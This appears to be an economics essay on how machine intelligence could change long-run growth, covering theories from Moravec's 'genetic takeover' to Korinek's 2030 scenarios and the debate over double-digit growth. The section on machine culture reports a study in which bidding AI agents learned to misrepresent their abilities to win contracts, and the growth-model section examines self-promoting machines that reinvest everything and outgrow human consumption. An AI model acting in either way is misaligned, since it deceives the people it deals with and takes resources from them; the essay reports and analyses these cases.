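An older idea is that culture could move from people to machines. Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that machines were taking over more and more of the work of maintaining human culture, and that once they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture would no longer need people. He called this a "genetic takeover", a phrase from a theory that early life switched from one genetic material to another.

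Tim Tyler calls the transition to machine intelligence a "memetic takeover" and describes history in terms of memes, ideas that compete to be copied. On this account, farming increased the number of human brains, writing made copying more accurate, and printing made it faster. Machines that copy ideas without a person would be the next step. Tyler adds that new technologies often replace old ones instead of descending from them. Typewriters, for instance, took little from the design of pens.

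Skepticblog's *Memes and the Singularity* discusses a similar proposal by the psychologist Susan Blackmore. She suggests that a third replicator is about to join genes and memes, namely information that machines copy, vary and select by themselves. One of her examples is Google, which copies web pages, selects from them and recombines the results, sometimes for other programs instead of people. The post is favorable to the idea but calls it "a bit fuzzy around the edges", because people still give the information its context and uses, and it would be hard to tell when machines had become independent.

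This vagueness makes the idea difficult to test. It implies no growth rate or date, and if machines still depend on people in fifty years, supporters can say the takeover is not yet complete. They could make the idea easier to test by naming a measurement, such as the share of new software that AI writes, tests and uses without a person reading it, and saying how fast it should rise.

In 2023, Levin Brinkmann and colleagues proposed the more modest concept of "machine culture," which is culture that machines generate or help to pass on, including the new strategies that game-playing programs discover. The concept does not require machines to be independent of people, and researchers can study parts of machine culture in experiments.

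Pilgrim and colleagues describe several experiments. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a game in which players can give resources to one another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and gave advice to the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o, so the result depended partly on the underlying model. The study had no control condition without selection, so some of the change may have come from the way newcomers rewrote strategies. In a 2026 study by Zonghao Ying and colleagues, agents that bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Those agents changed individually, without selection among them.

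These experiments show that ideas can persist and change as they pass between AI systems, but not that the ideas accumulate into better technology, a process that took human societies many generations.

### Selection in a growth model

None of these accounts predicts how fast output would grow. Hendrycks, Tyler and Blackmore reason by analogy with evolution and do not model production. Lo and Zhao's equations describe growth in the numbers of people and machines, not output. Ely and Szentes include a production function, but they assume a fixed supply of electricity, so output cannot keep growing.

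Selection could affect the growth rate if the supply of energy expanded along with the machines. In Binder's estimates, a fully automated economy grows at a continuous rate of 59 percent a year if it reinvests everything, and 32 percent if people consume part of the output. If most of the economy grew at the lower rate while a small group of self-promoting machines reinvested everything and grew at the higher one, the group would gain on the rest at a continuous rate of 27 percent a year. Starting from one millionth of the economy, it would match the rest after ln(1,000,000)/0.27, or about 51 years. By then, growth in total output would have risen from 32 percent to about 45 percent, and the share of output that people consumed would have fallen by half. Thrifty human owners could have the same effect, but they could later decide to spend their wealth.

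Energy would probably run short first. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would match the sunlight reaching the ground after about twelve doublings, which would take about 26 years at the lower growth rate. In that time, the self-promoting machines would gain on the rest by a factor of e^(0.27 × 26), or about 1,100, so they could catch up only if they started as roughly a thousandth of the economy or more. After those 26 years, the energy supply would be nearly fixed, as in Ely and Szentes's model, and self-promoting machines could spread only by taking energy from other uses.

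## Other theories of long-run technological change

In most of the growth models above, research raises the level of technology, and the main question is how fast the supply of researchers can grow. Rival theories hold that technological change is limited by something else, such as schooling, inventors' profits, the testing of ideas, the spread of new methods or the supply of energy. Economists and historians developed these theories mostly to explain a past in which people did the research, so applying them to machines often requires inference.

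### Schooling and profit

Unified growth theory, which Oded Galor and David Weil set out in 2000, explains both the long stagnation before 1800 and the growth since with one set of equations. A larger population has more ideas. Faster technical progress then makes education more valuable, because educated people adapt more easily to new methods. Parents respond by having fewer children and educating them better, and those children speed up progress further. (Galor and Moav later added inherited preferences to this loop.)

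In this theory, the number of people and their schooling limit growth, but neither would matter much if machines did the research. The theory also implies that parents might return to having more children if machines made education less valuable. Suppose education costs parents $200,000 and raises a child's lifetime earnings by $1 million. If machines cut that gain to $100,000, education would cost more than it added to earnings. But Zakharenko's evidence that outside contact lowers fertility suggests that customs could keep families small anyway.

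Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize with Mokyr, put profit at the centre of a 1992 model of creative destruction. A firm that improves a product earns monopoly profits until a rival's better version takes the market. An innovation is therefore worth

annual profit / (interest rate + annual rate of replacement)

An innovation that earns a profit of $10 million a year is worth $100 million if the interest rate is 5 percent and rivals replace innovations at a rate of 5 percent a year. If AI helps rivals so much that the replacement rate rises to 50 percent, the innovation is worth only $18 million. A firm that was just breaking even on research would then stop doing research unless AI also cut its research costs by 82 percent.

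Bazzichi and colleagues use a model of this kind to study how ambitious research will be. AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, but it also shortens the monopoly that rewards such risky work. Under some conditions, firms become more ambitious as AI takes over the first research tasks, then turn to small improvements once it has taken over enough tasks. Growth may still rise because innovations arrive more often, but it can also slow. The evidence they review is mixed. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has narrowed by almost 5 percent. But AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, drew researchers towards proteins whose structures had been unknown.

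If machines did all the inventing, the profit motive might stop mattering. Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, argues that governments could then share out the machines' earnings without reducing future growth. This goes too far, because somebody would still have to invest output in chips and power stations instead of consuming it, and growth in the AK model depends on that choice. A public owner could invest too, but it might save less. Francois also expects people to still have plenty of work deciding what the machines should aim for, since goals that people programmed in 2035 might no longer suit them in 2050.

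### Testing combinations of ideas

Many inventions combine older ones. Edison thought of domestic electric lighting by combining his light bulb with the existing idea of a gas distribution network. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, turned this observation into a growth model in which researchers cross existing ideas as plant breeders cross varieties. In 2009, the economist W. Brian Arthur built a general theory of technology on the same observation, adding that newly discovered natural phenomena supply new components.

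The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the argument with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. Most pairs are useless, like chicken ice cream, but suppose 1 percent work. Testing every pair then yields 49 new ideas, each of which can be paired with every other idea, old or new. The table continues the example, rounding down and assuming each test costs $1 million.

| Round | Useful ideas | Untested pairs | Cost of testing them all |
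|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | $11 billion |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | $128 billion |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | $153 trillion |
| 7 | 1.5 million | 1.2 trillion | $1.2 million trillion |

In the later rounds, the new stock of ideas is roughly the square of the old one divided by 200, so the number of digits almost doubles each time. This is faster than any exponential growth. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a similar process, with random tinkering in place of deliberate research, to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their model, a very long period of slow change always ends in a sudden take-off. That broadly fits history, but it does not explain when or where the take-off happened, or why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since.

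Weitzman attributes the steadiness to the cost of testing. American output in 2020 was $21 trillion, so the country could have paid for every test up to round 5 with less than a tenth of its income, but its whole income would not have covered round 6. From then on, there are already more combinations than anyone can try, so extra ones add nothing and growth depends on how much money goes into testing.

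Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, write this as

dA/dt = sY/Φ

where A is the stock of useful ideas, Y is output, s is the share of output that goes to research and Φ is the cost of finding one more useful idea. As untested combinations pile up, Φ settles at a constant. More ideas raise output, output pays for more tests, and the economy grows exponentially. It also needs enough capital at the start, since below a certain level research is never worth its cost and the economy stagnates.

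Automated testing would lower Φ. In the Cobb-Douglas version of the model, with capital's exponent at one third, a one-off tenfold fall in Φ makes the return on investment 4.6 times as high. If the return starts at 5 percent, savers discount the future by 3 percent and they value each percentage gain in consumption equally, growth rises permanently from 2 to 20 percent a year. If Φ kept falling, growth would keep accelerating. If Φ fell in proportion to the number of ideas already found, dA/dt would be proportional to A², and A would go to infinity in finite time. But if complicated ideas become harder to combine, growth can stop.

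These numbers probably exaggerate the effect. In the same equations, doubling the population raises growth as much as halving Φ does, yet a century of population growth did not raise the American growth rate. Cheaper testing would also restore the original explosion only briefly. With output fixed at $21 trillion, the country could test everything in round 6 at $137,000 per test, in round 7 at $17.50, and in round 8 only at less than a millionth of a dollar.

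AI could help more by discarding bad combinations before anyone tests them. If one test in ten succeeded instead of one in a hundred, the cost per useful idea would again fall tenfold. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) models this kind of search. A researcher can draw on A^φ of the world's A ideas, which makes 2^(A^φ) possible combinations. With 100 ideas and φ at 0.5, the researcher has access to 10 ideas and 1,024 combinations. A search tool that raised φ to 0.6 would increase this to about 16 ideas and 59,000 combinations. In the model's limiting case, however, discoveries are proportional to the number of accessible ideas, so they rise by only 58 percent while combinations rise 58-fold. This case is the usual idea production function, in which steady progress needs ever more researchers.

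No search tool could examine every combination of ideas. Just 266 ideas have about as many combinations as the observable universe has atoms, and the American patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 detailed classes. But a good tool does not have to examine them all, just as a chess program does not have to examine every possible game.

Automated research in 2025 still required testing many ideas for each success. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system whose developers tried about ten ideas for each one that beat an existing method. It also cites a system that generated roughly 5,000 ideas, of which 21 led to genuine advances. AI has improved a great deal since, so these rates are probably out of date. They also come from computer science, where testing an idea usually means running a program. New drugs need trials in patients, and better screening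 software does not shorten the time patients take to respond.

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, finds it "somewhat disappointing" that the number of combinations plays no formal role in Weitzman's growth rate, and proposes a model in which it does. Each combination, or recipe, has a productivity drawn at random, and people use only the best one. If researchers have tried K recipes, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1/K. When productivity follows a bell curve, beating a recipe one standard deviation above the average takes about six attempts, and beating one five standard deviations above it takes more than three million.

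Record-breaking recipes would soon become very rare if the number of recipes grew only exponentially. But N ingredients make 2^N recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number. If the recipes' productivity follows a simple thin-tailed distribution, the productivity of the best recipe rises in proportion to N, so 2 percent annual growth in the number of ingredients produces 2 percent economic growth. Jones's model predicts that steady growth needs a rising flow of valuable new ideas, whereas an earlier model by Samuel Kortum predicts a constant flow. The number of patents has risen, as Jones's model predicts, though changes in patent law and business strategy could also have raised it.

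The psychohistory essay points out that Jones's result assumes people can sort through recipes at almost no cost. If every recipe required a costly experiment, progress would slow, because research budgets cannot double with each new ingredient. So in this model too, how much machines add depends on whether they can recognise a good combination without building it.

### Firms and energy

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter doubted that firms can calculate the value of an innovation. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), firms follow routines, such as a way of setting prices or running a laboratory. A firm that earns too little looks for a better routine by trying small changes or imitating a rival, while profitable firms expand. Although the firms in their simulations did not maximise profits, the simulated economies produced growth, wages and capital much like those in the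 American data Solow had studied.

Growth in this theory depends on how varied the routines are and how quickly firms can find and copy good ones. People often cannot explain what they do well, so a routine may leave with the employee who knows it, whereas a machine's routine is a file that a firm can keep and copy. Crawford, in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, suggests that firms could test each change on a fleet of identical AI workers and keep whatever works, which is impossible with human staff who differ and keep leaving. Selection would then be much faster, but there would be less variety to select from if every firm rented the same few AI models.

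Faster selection need not benefit consumers. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines an economy in which very advanced machines make firms' decisions and governments hardly interfere. Firms grow by reinvesting retained earnings, the output left after wages, payments to owners, depreciation and taxes, so firms that retain more grow faster. Pueyo argues that such competition could favour firms that pay people as little as possible, or that have no human owners. The result resembles Ely and Szentes's self-promoting machines, but it depends on governments neither taxing these firms nor changing the law.

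Pueyo also expects energy to limit growth. Advanced technology could recover scattered minerals or make substitutes for scarce biological materials, but doing so would always take energy. Even fusion, or solar power beamed from space, would eventually overheat the planet, since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If energy use doubled every 18 months, in about nine years it would reach 1 percent of the sunlight at ground level and warm the Earth roughly as much as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Output could still grow through online services, but an economy full of virtual goods might leave food so scarce that a tiny share of an enormous total income would buy very little of it.

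In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022), the historian Ian Morris argues that prosperity depends on energy and has grown because people found ways to capture more of it and use it better. By his estimate, energy capture doubled about every 2,500 years between 10,000 BC and 1800, and about every 75 years since. Farming societies could capture only so much energy. Rome reached this limit around AD 100, Song China around 1100, and much of Eurasia around 1700, before fossil fuels removed it. Rome and Song China both declined under some mixture of migration, epidemics, failing states, broken trade routes and climate change. After Rome's decline, energy capture took about a thousand years to return to Roman levels.

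On this view, machine labour would transform growth only if it also brought much more usable energy, and the gains could later be lost. The theory fits farming societies better than recent decades. American energy use per person has fallen since the 1970s, while income per person has more than doubled. Crawford, in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, also objects that natural resources are a product of knowledge. This is a good objection for oil, which was of little use before people learned to refine it, but a weaker one for waste heat, which no discovery is likely to eliminate.

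### Accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, does not expect technological progress to reach a limit soon. In 1999 he proposed a "law of accelerating returns," under which each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next. When one method nears its limits, as vacuum tubes did, another takes over and the overall trend continues. Kurzweil concludes that even the rate of exponential growth rises over time. On this view, machine researchers would continue a very old trend. In 2005 he predicted a singularity for 2045, using the word loosely to mean a transformation of human life.

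His best evidence is the falling cost of computing. But computing has improved enormously for decades without making national output grow faster, and his law has no term for ideas getting harder to find. It describes some industries well but doesn't explain why the whole economy should follow them.

Crawford defends a milder version. Like Hanson, he extrapolates from earlier growth modes. A fourth mode would bring double-digit growth, and he thinks AI is the most likely cause. Growth would stop accelerating once machines had found the best technology that physics allows, but the economy could still grow at a constant rate by adding capital. However, he expects AI to take decades to transform most sectors, because the people who adapt it to each new job will at first work at human speed. Earlier technologies also spread slowly. Farming advanced by about a kilometre a year, and horses still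 pulled most ploughs and carriages two centuries after the first steam engines.

### Slow adoption

In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the classic account of why the gains from a new technology can be delayed. They defined a general-purpose technology as one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that makes further inventions worthwhile in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example. Factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained much more after engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took about forty years. Producers and users of the technology also wait for each other, because each side's investment pays off only if the other invests too.

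Carlota Perez (2002) extends the idea to whole economies. She divides the period since 1771 into five technological revolutions, each lasting about half a century. In the first part of each revolution, investors pour money into the new industry, often until a crash. In the second part, governments and firms adapt their institutions and the benefits spread. Because there are only five cases, and some freedom in choosing their dates, the pattern is weak evidence about how long a sixth would last.

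Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this tradition to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their theory is the most serious diffusion-based rival to the growth models, partly because it allows for AI to keep improving. Derek Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they consider AI important and place it in the same line as electricity, the car and the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, the last of which happens only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says transformative effects will arrive "over decades."

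Radiology fits their account. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them. Hospitals adopted the technology quickly, but it changed radiologists' jobs rather than eliminating them.

Critics have mostly attacked the word "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that when machines replaced physical labor, people could move to mental work. If machines replace mental work as well, it is unclear where people would move next. Growth models draw a similar distinction between machines that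 help workers and machines that can be workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They stress that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so society has many chances to shape the results. They say this would hold even if AI systems improved themselves. This claim challenges the models of automated research, in which better software quickly leads to more output or research.

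Growth could be unusually fast even if adoption is slow. If AI eventually raises output tenfold, spreading the gain over forty years would add about 6 percentage points to annual growth, three times the usual growth rate of US output per person. Spreading it over ten years would add 26 points.

AI could carry out part of its own adoption, which is a harder problem for the theory. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. New firms built around machines might also not wait for old firms to change. If such firms made up 1 percent of the economy and grew by 30 percent a year while the rest grew by 2 percent, they would make up half of the economy in about 19 years. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that these firms would still need customers, permits, insurance and courts, all of which work at human speed.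 This answer is convincing for hospitals and power stations, but much less so for software and for research that machines can check on their own.

Some of these theories are compatible. For example, cheap testing could raise the supply of inventions while slow adoption delayed their effect on output. But the theories imply different effects of machine labour, and different evidence would count against each.

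| Theory | What drives technology | What limits growth | Effect of machine labour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-intelligence models | Labour and research that investment can expand | Tasks machines cannot do, harder ideas, building time | Much faster growth if few bottlenecks remain | Machines do nearly all work for a decade, but growth barely rises |
| Unified growth theory | Population and education | Number and schooling of people | Progress no longer depends on schooling, and births may rise | Education stops paying, but family size and schooling stay the same |
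| Creative destruction | Temporary monopoly profits | Incentives to invest in research | More innovation, perhaps in smaller steps | Private research keeps growing although inventors expect no profit |
| Evolutionary economics | Selection among firms' routines | Variety, and the speed of search and copying | Faster copying and selection, perhaps less variety | Firms with better routines do not expand faster than others |
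| Recombination | New combinations of old ideas | Cost of testing and sorting them | Faster growth if tests keep getting cheaper | Tests become far cheaper, but useful ideas arrive no faster |
| General-purpose technologies and AI as normal technology | Inventions that many industries adapt to their needs | Time to reorganise firms and institutions | Large effects over decades | Output surges across most industries within a few years |
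| Accelerating returns | Better tools for making tools | Physical limits, still far away | An old acceleration continues | AI keeps improving for decades, but growth stays flat |
| Energy and ecological limits | Shared learning about how to capture and use energy | Fuel, materials and waste heat | A boom that ends unless usable energy expands | Material output rises many times over with no increase in energy use |

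## Forecasts with numbers and the evidence so far

Most growth models describe what would happen if machines could do certain kinds of work, but not when. To turn one into a forecast, an economist has to choose numbers for how much work AI can do, how much of it people hand over, and how much they save by doing so. Published forecasts differ by orders of magnitude, largely because of these choices.

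### Acemoglu's estimate from 2024

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He used a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten, in which the economy's gain from small changes is the saving on each task multiplied by that task's share of total spending, summed over all tasks.

Acemoglu took his inputs from earlier studies. AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within a decade, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. In early trials, chatbots had cut labour costs by an average of 27 percent, which Acemoglu converted into a saving of about 14.4 percent on the total cost of a task. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent. Acemoglu concluded that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic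 gains", as Wells (2026) reports in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*.

The same arithmetic can give a far higher number. Cunningham (2025), who has compiled forecasts of AI's effect on growth, quotes a calculation in which AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive. If cognitive work is 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 18 percent, which is 27 times Acemoglu's figure. Most of the gap arises because this calculation assumes AI affects 60 percent of the economy, compared with 4.6 percent in Acemoglu's estimate.

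By mid-2026, there was some evidence on these inputs. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that people were using AI in about 14 percent of tasks, weighted by pay, but only about a tenth of the time, so it was involved in 1.4 percent of all work. They assume that AI cut the cost of that work by between 26 and 36 percent. Hulten's formula then gives a productivity gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent, which is roughly half of Acemoglu's maximum for the decade, reached in the first quarter of it. These estimates are rough, but AI use is still growing quickly, so his maximum will probably prove too low.

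Acemoglu's figure for labour savings has held up fairly well. His 23 percent figure was weaker because it came from a study of computer vision, which was always an imperfect guide to systems that write code and draft contracts. He also commented in a Kent Clark Center survey of economists that applications able to raise productivity "aren't around yet". Such applications now exist for programming, but his other comment, that complex organisations take time to adopt them, still looks right.

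### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and his co-authors build a full model of the American economy around Hulten's formula and run it to the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute published their paper in September 2026. The institute belongs to the company that makes the AI system Claude, so it has an interest in AI seeming important, and some of the paper's data on AI use come from conversations with Claude. However, the researchers attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and the mildest is close to Acemoglu's estimate.

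Output in the model depends on many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, so the tasks that people still do act as bottlenecks. Workers belong to one of two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62 percent of them, and AI can eventually affect all of this work. It does not affect the other occupations, because the model leaves out advances in robotics. The productivity gain is approximately

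0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is the labour share, m is the share of tasks that AI can affect, d is the fraction of that work for which people actually use it, and a is the logarithm of the productivity gain where they do. In the "substantial" scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. GDP rises by more, 8.3 percent, because AI also makes investment more profitable. The capital stock ends up 14 percent larger, which accounts for about 5 points of the increase.

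| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of that work using AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
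| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Between the modest and extreme scenarios, m, d and a each differ by at most a factor of three, but their product differs by a factor of 20. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all work by 2030, which is almost half of today's cognitive work. AI's share would have to double every nine or ten months to reach that level from 1.4 percent in mid-2026. It doubles about every 14 months in the substantial scenario and about every 28 in the modest one. Anyone who tracked this share for a couple of years could tell the scenarios apart long before 2030.

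The extreme scenario's growth of 15 percent is half the usual threshold for explosive growth, and it would probably not last in this model. AI can at most take over all cognitive work, so its share of tasks could only about double again after 2030. Sustaining 15 percent growth would require robots that could do physical work, or gains per task that kept rising.

The last two assumptions in the table mainly affect who receives the income. In the extreme scenario, workers get 45 percent of a GDP that is 32 percent larger, which is almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, so owners of capital receive the entire gain. Workers outside the cognitive occupations do well because their labour becomes relatively scarce, while cognitive workers' total pay falls by 31 percent. Korinek and his co-authors calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States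 spends on Social Security and Medicare, would make up this loss.

The wage results are less robust than the output results. They depend on how much more capital investors supply when returns rise, which nobody has measured for an AI boom. The researchers assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3 percent. If supply increased by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9 percent below its path without AI, instead of 10 percent above it. If investors supplied any amount of capital without any rise in the rental price, the average wage would be 30 percent above that path.

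Whether cognitive workers lose mainly through lower wages or unemployment also depends on how quickly wages adjust. If wages could fall at once, cognitive wages would drop by 42 percent, but unemployment would rise little. If wages adjusted very slowly, cognitive wages would be about 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

Research adds little to growth in the model. The model devotes the same share of GDP to research with or without AI, so an economy that is a third larger does about a third more research, and new ideas then take decades to accumulate. By 2030, the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI. The researchers call this a probable lower bound because better research does not lead to more automation in their model. The user can account for AI systems speeding up their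 own improvement only by assuming a higher gain per task. The scenarios therefore provide almost no evidence about whether automated research would set off an explosion.

### The case against double-digit growth

People who work at AI companies often expect much faster growth than economists do. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, who advises people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. Moll and Imas think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. That baseline is close to the substantial scenario's rate for 2030.

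They think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, and they accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. They start by suggesting that we ask how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year is 10 times as large after 15 years and 100 times as large after 30.

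A slow start raises the growth rate needed later. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year for the first five years, it has to grow by 6.1 percent a year for the next ten to double within 15 years. This exercise is a good check on careless forecasts, but it is weak evidence by itself because people's sense of how rich a country could plausibly become in 15 years comes from a world in which workers were always scarce.

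The rest of the argument is that double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold together.

The first is fast automation across the whole economy. Full breadth may not be necessary, since growth reaches 15 percent in the extreme scenario with machines doing 27 percent of tasks on their own, and Potlogea and Ho found growth above 20 percent at a similar level of automation. But both results depend on automation happening quickly. They suggest that partial automation can matter a lot, but they don't show that firms will reorganise a quarter of all work within a few years.

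People must also keep spending heavily on what machines produce. They might instead spend more on things that still need human labour or scarce materials, such as jobs that machines do badly or services that customers want from a person. This is Baumol's cost disease, and the extreme scenario already includes it through the low elasticity between tasks. It slows growth more as automated goods get cheaper, so it is a better argument against decades of double-digit growth than against a few years of it.

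The third condition is that somebody buys the output and firms invest to produce it. Falling wages could weaken demand, as Imas had warned. In most growth models this isn't a problem, because owners invest the income they don't consume, and demand shifts from consumer goods to machines. But firms invest only if they expect to sell something eventually. A loss of confidence could cause a slump, which these models cannot represent. Korinek and his co-authors leave such slumps out of theirs.

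Moll and Imas also require that AI-driven cyberattacks destroy little economic value. If an economy were growing by 15 percent a year, a single attack that wiped out 5 percent of a year's output would set it back about four months. Attacks would have to be frequent, or frighten firms away from using AI, to keep growth in single digits.

Their last condition, explosive technological progress from automated research, seems unnecessary for a short burst of fast growth, because research contributes almost nothing to growth in the extreme scenario. Such progress matters more for how long fast growth could continue.

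The five conditions are not independent, since AI good enough to automate most work quickly would probably also be good at research, and at least one condition is not strictly needed. Multiplying their probabilities, which gives 17 percent if each has a 70 percent chance, therefore probably produces too low a figure. The speed of automation is the most important point in dispute. The historical record supports Moll and Imas on this point, though no earlier technology could help to install itself.

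Moll has also bet on a related claim. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. At those odds, the bet is fair if the chance of this happening is 20 percent. The bet is an imperfect measure of what either side believes, because the winnings would be worth less to MacAskill's side if everyone had suddenly become much richer.

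### Why debate has not brought agreement

Cunningham's compendium divides forecasters into AI insiders and a group of economists and institutions. According to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), almost all the economists expect growth below 3 percent a year, while the insiders expect far more, in some cases 30 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to narrow this kind of gap in 2022. It asked 89 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 80 AI experts whether world output would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster gave this a 5 percent chance and the median expert 25 percent. Participants then read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent while the experts'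 remained at 25 percent, so the experts' estimate went from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

Participants had dozens of other questions, so they might not have thought hard enough about this one. The institute therefore brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Over two months, each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the opposing arguments to the other side's satisfaction, but their forecasts still did not converge.

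The *Asterisk* essay, by a sceptic of explosive growth, suggests that the arguments are too weak to overcome people's starting beliefs. Suppose a new argument is twice as likely to look convincing in a world headed for explosive growth as in one that isn't. Someone who started at 5 percent should move to about 10 percent, and someone who started at 25 percent should move to 40. Both have reasoned correctly, but they still disagree widely. Moving the first person to 25 percent would take evidence more than six times as likely in a world headed for explosive growth as in one that isn't.

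Economic models rarely provide evidence that strong. According to the essay, Jones and Tonetti's model produces either an explosion or business as usual, depending on the assumptions. A reader who already finds one set of assumptions more plausible has little reason to change their mind.

Moll and Imas offer a different explanation, that people at AI companies extrapolate from their own surroundings, want to believe their work is important, or find the mathematics of growth theory attractive. This may be true of some, but a similar explanation applies in the other direction to economists, who have spent their careers with data in which growth hardly ever changed.

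The public is divided too. In August 2026, Korinek and his co-authors surveyed 10,980 American adults. Of these, 39 percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40 percent thought it never would. About 30 percent expected AI to save no time even on tasks suited to it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half.

When the researchers put people's answers into their model, the median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 10 percent. The survey asked about AI's abilities and use instead of GDP, and only 3,259 people answered every question the model needed, so these are not really the public's growth forecasts.

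### Productivity up to late 2026

The three scenarios imply almost the same GDP until mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027. Data from 2026 therefore cannot rule out any scenario, but they can show whether AI has begun to affect productivity.

American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate, reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). On 8 December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised this to 4.9 percent, the highest rate in six years, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It also raised the increase over the whole year, which is a better guide than a single quarter, from the 2.1 percent reported in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent. The 1.3-point revision to the quarterly rate is larger than most estimates of AI's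 total contribution so far.

Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, but this only brings growth back to about its average since 1947, 2.2 percent. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year. The labour share in the business sector reached 52.7 percent, its lowest since records began in 1947. The 60 percent in the scenarios is based on a different measure. Models of automation predict such a fall, but the labour share was already declining long before language models existed.

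Most economists who have looked for AI's part in the recent improvement in productivity have found little. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had little effect on total productivity so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) find that a few industries account for most of the gains since late 2022. Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but this explains little of the overall change.

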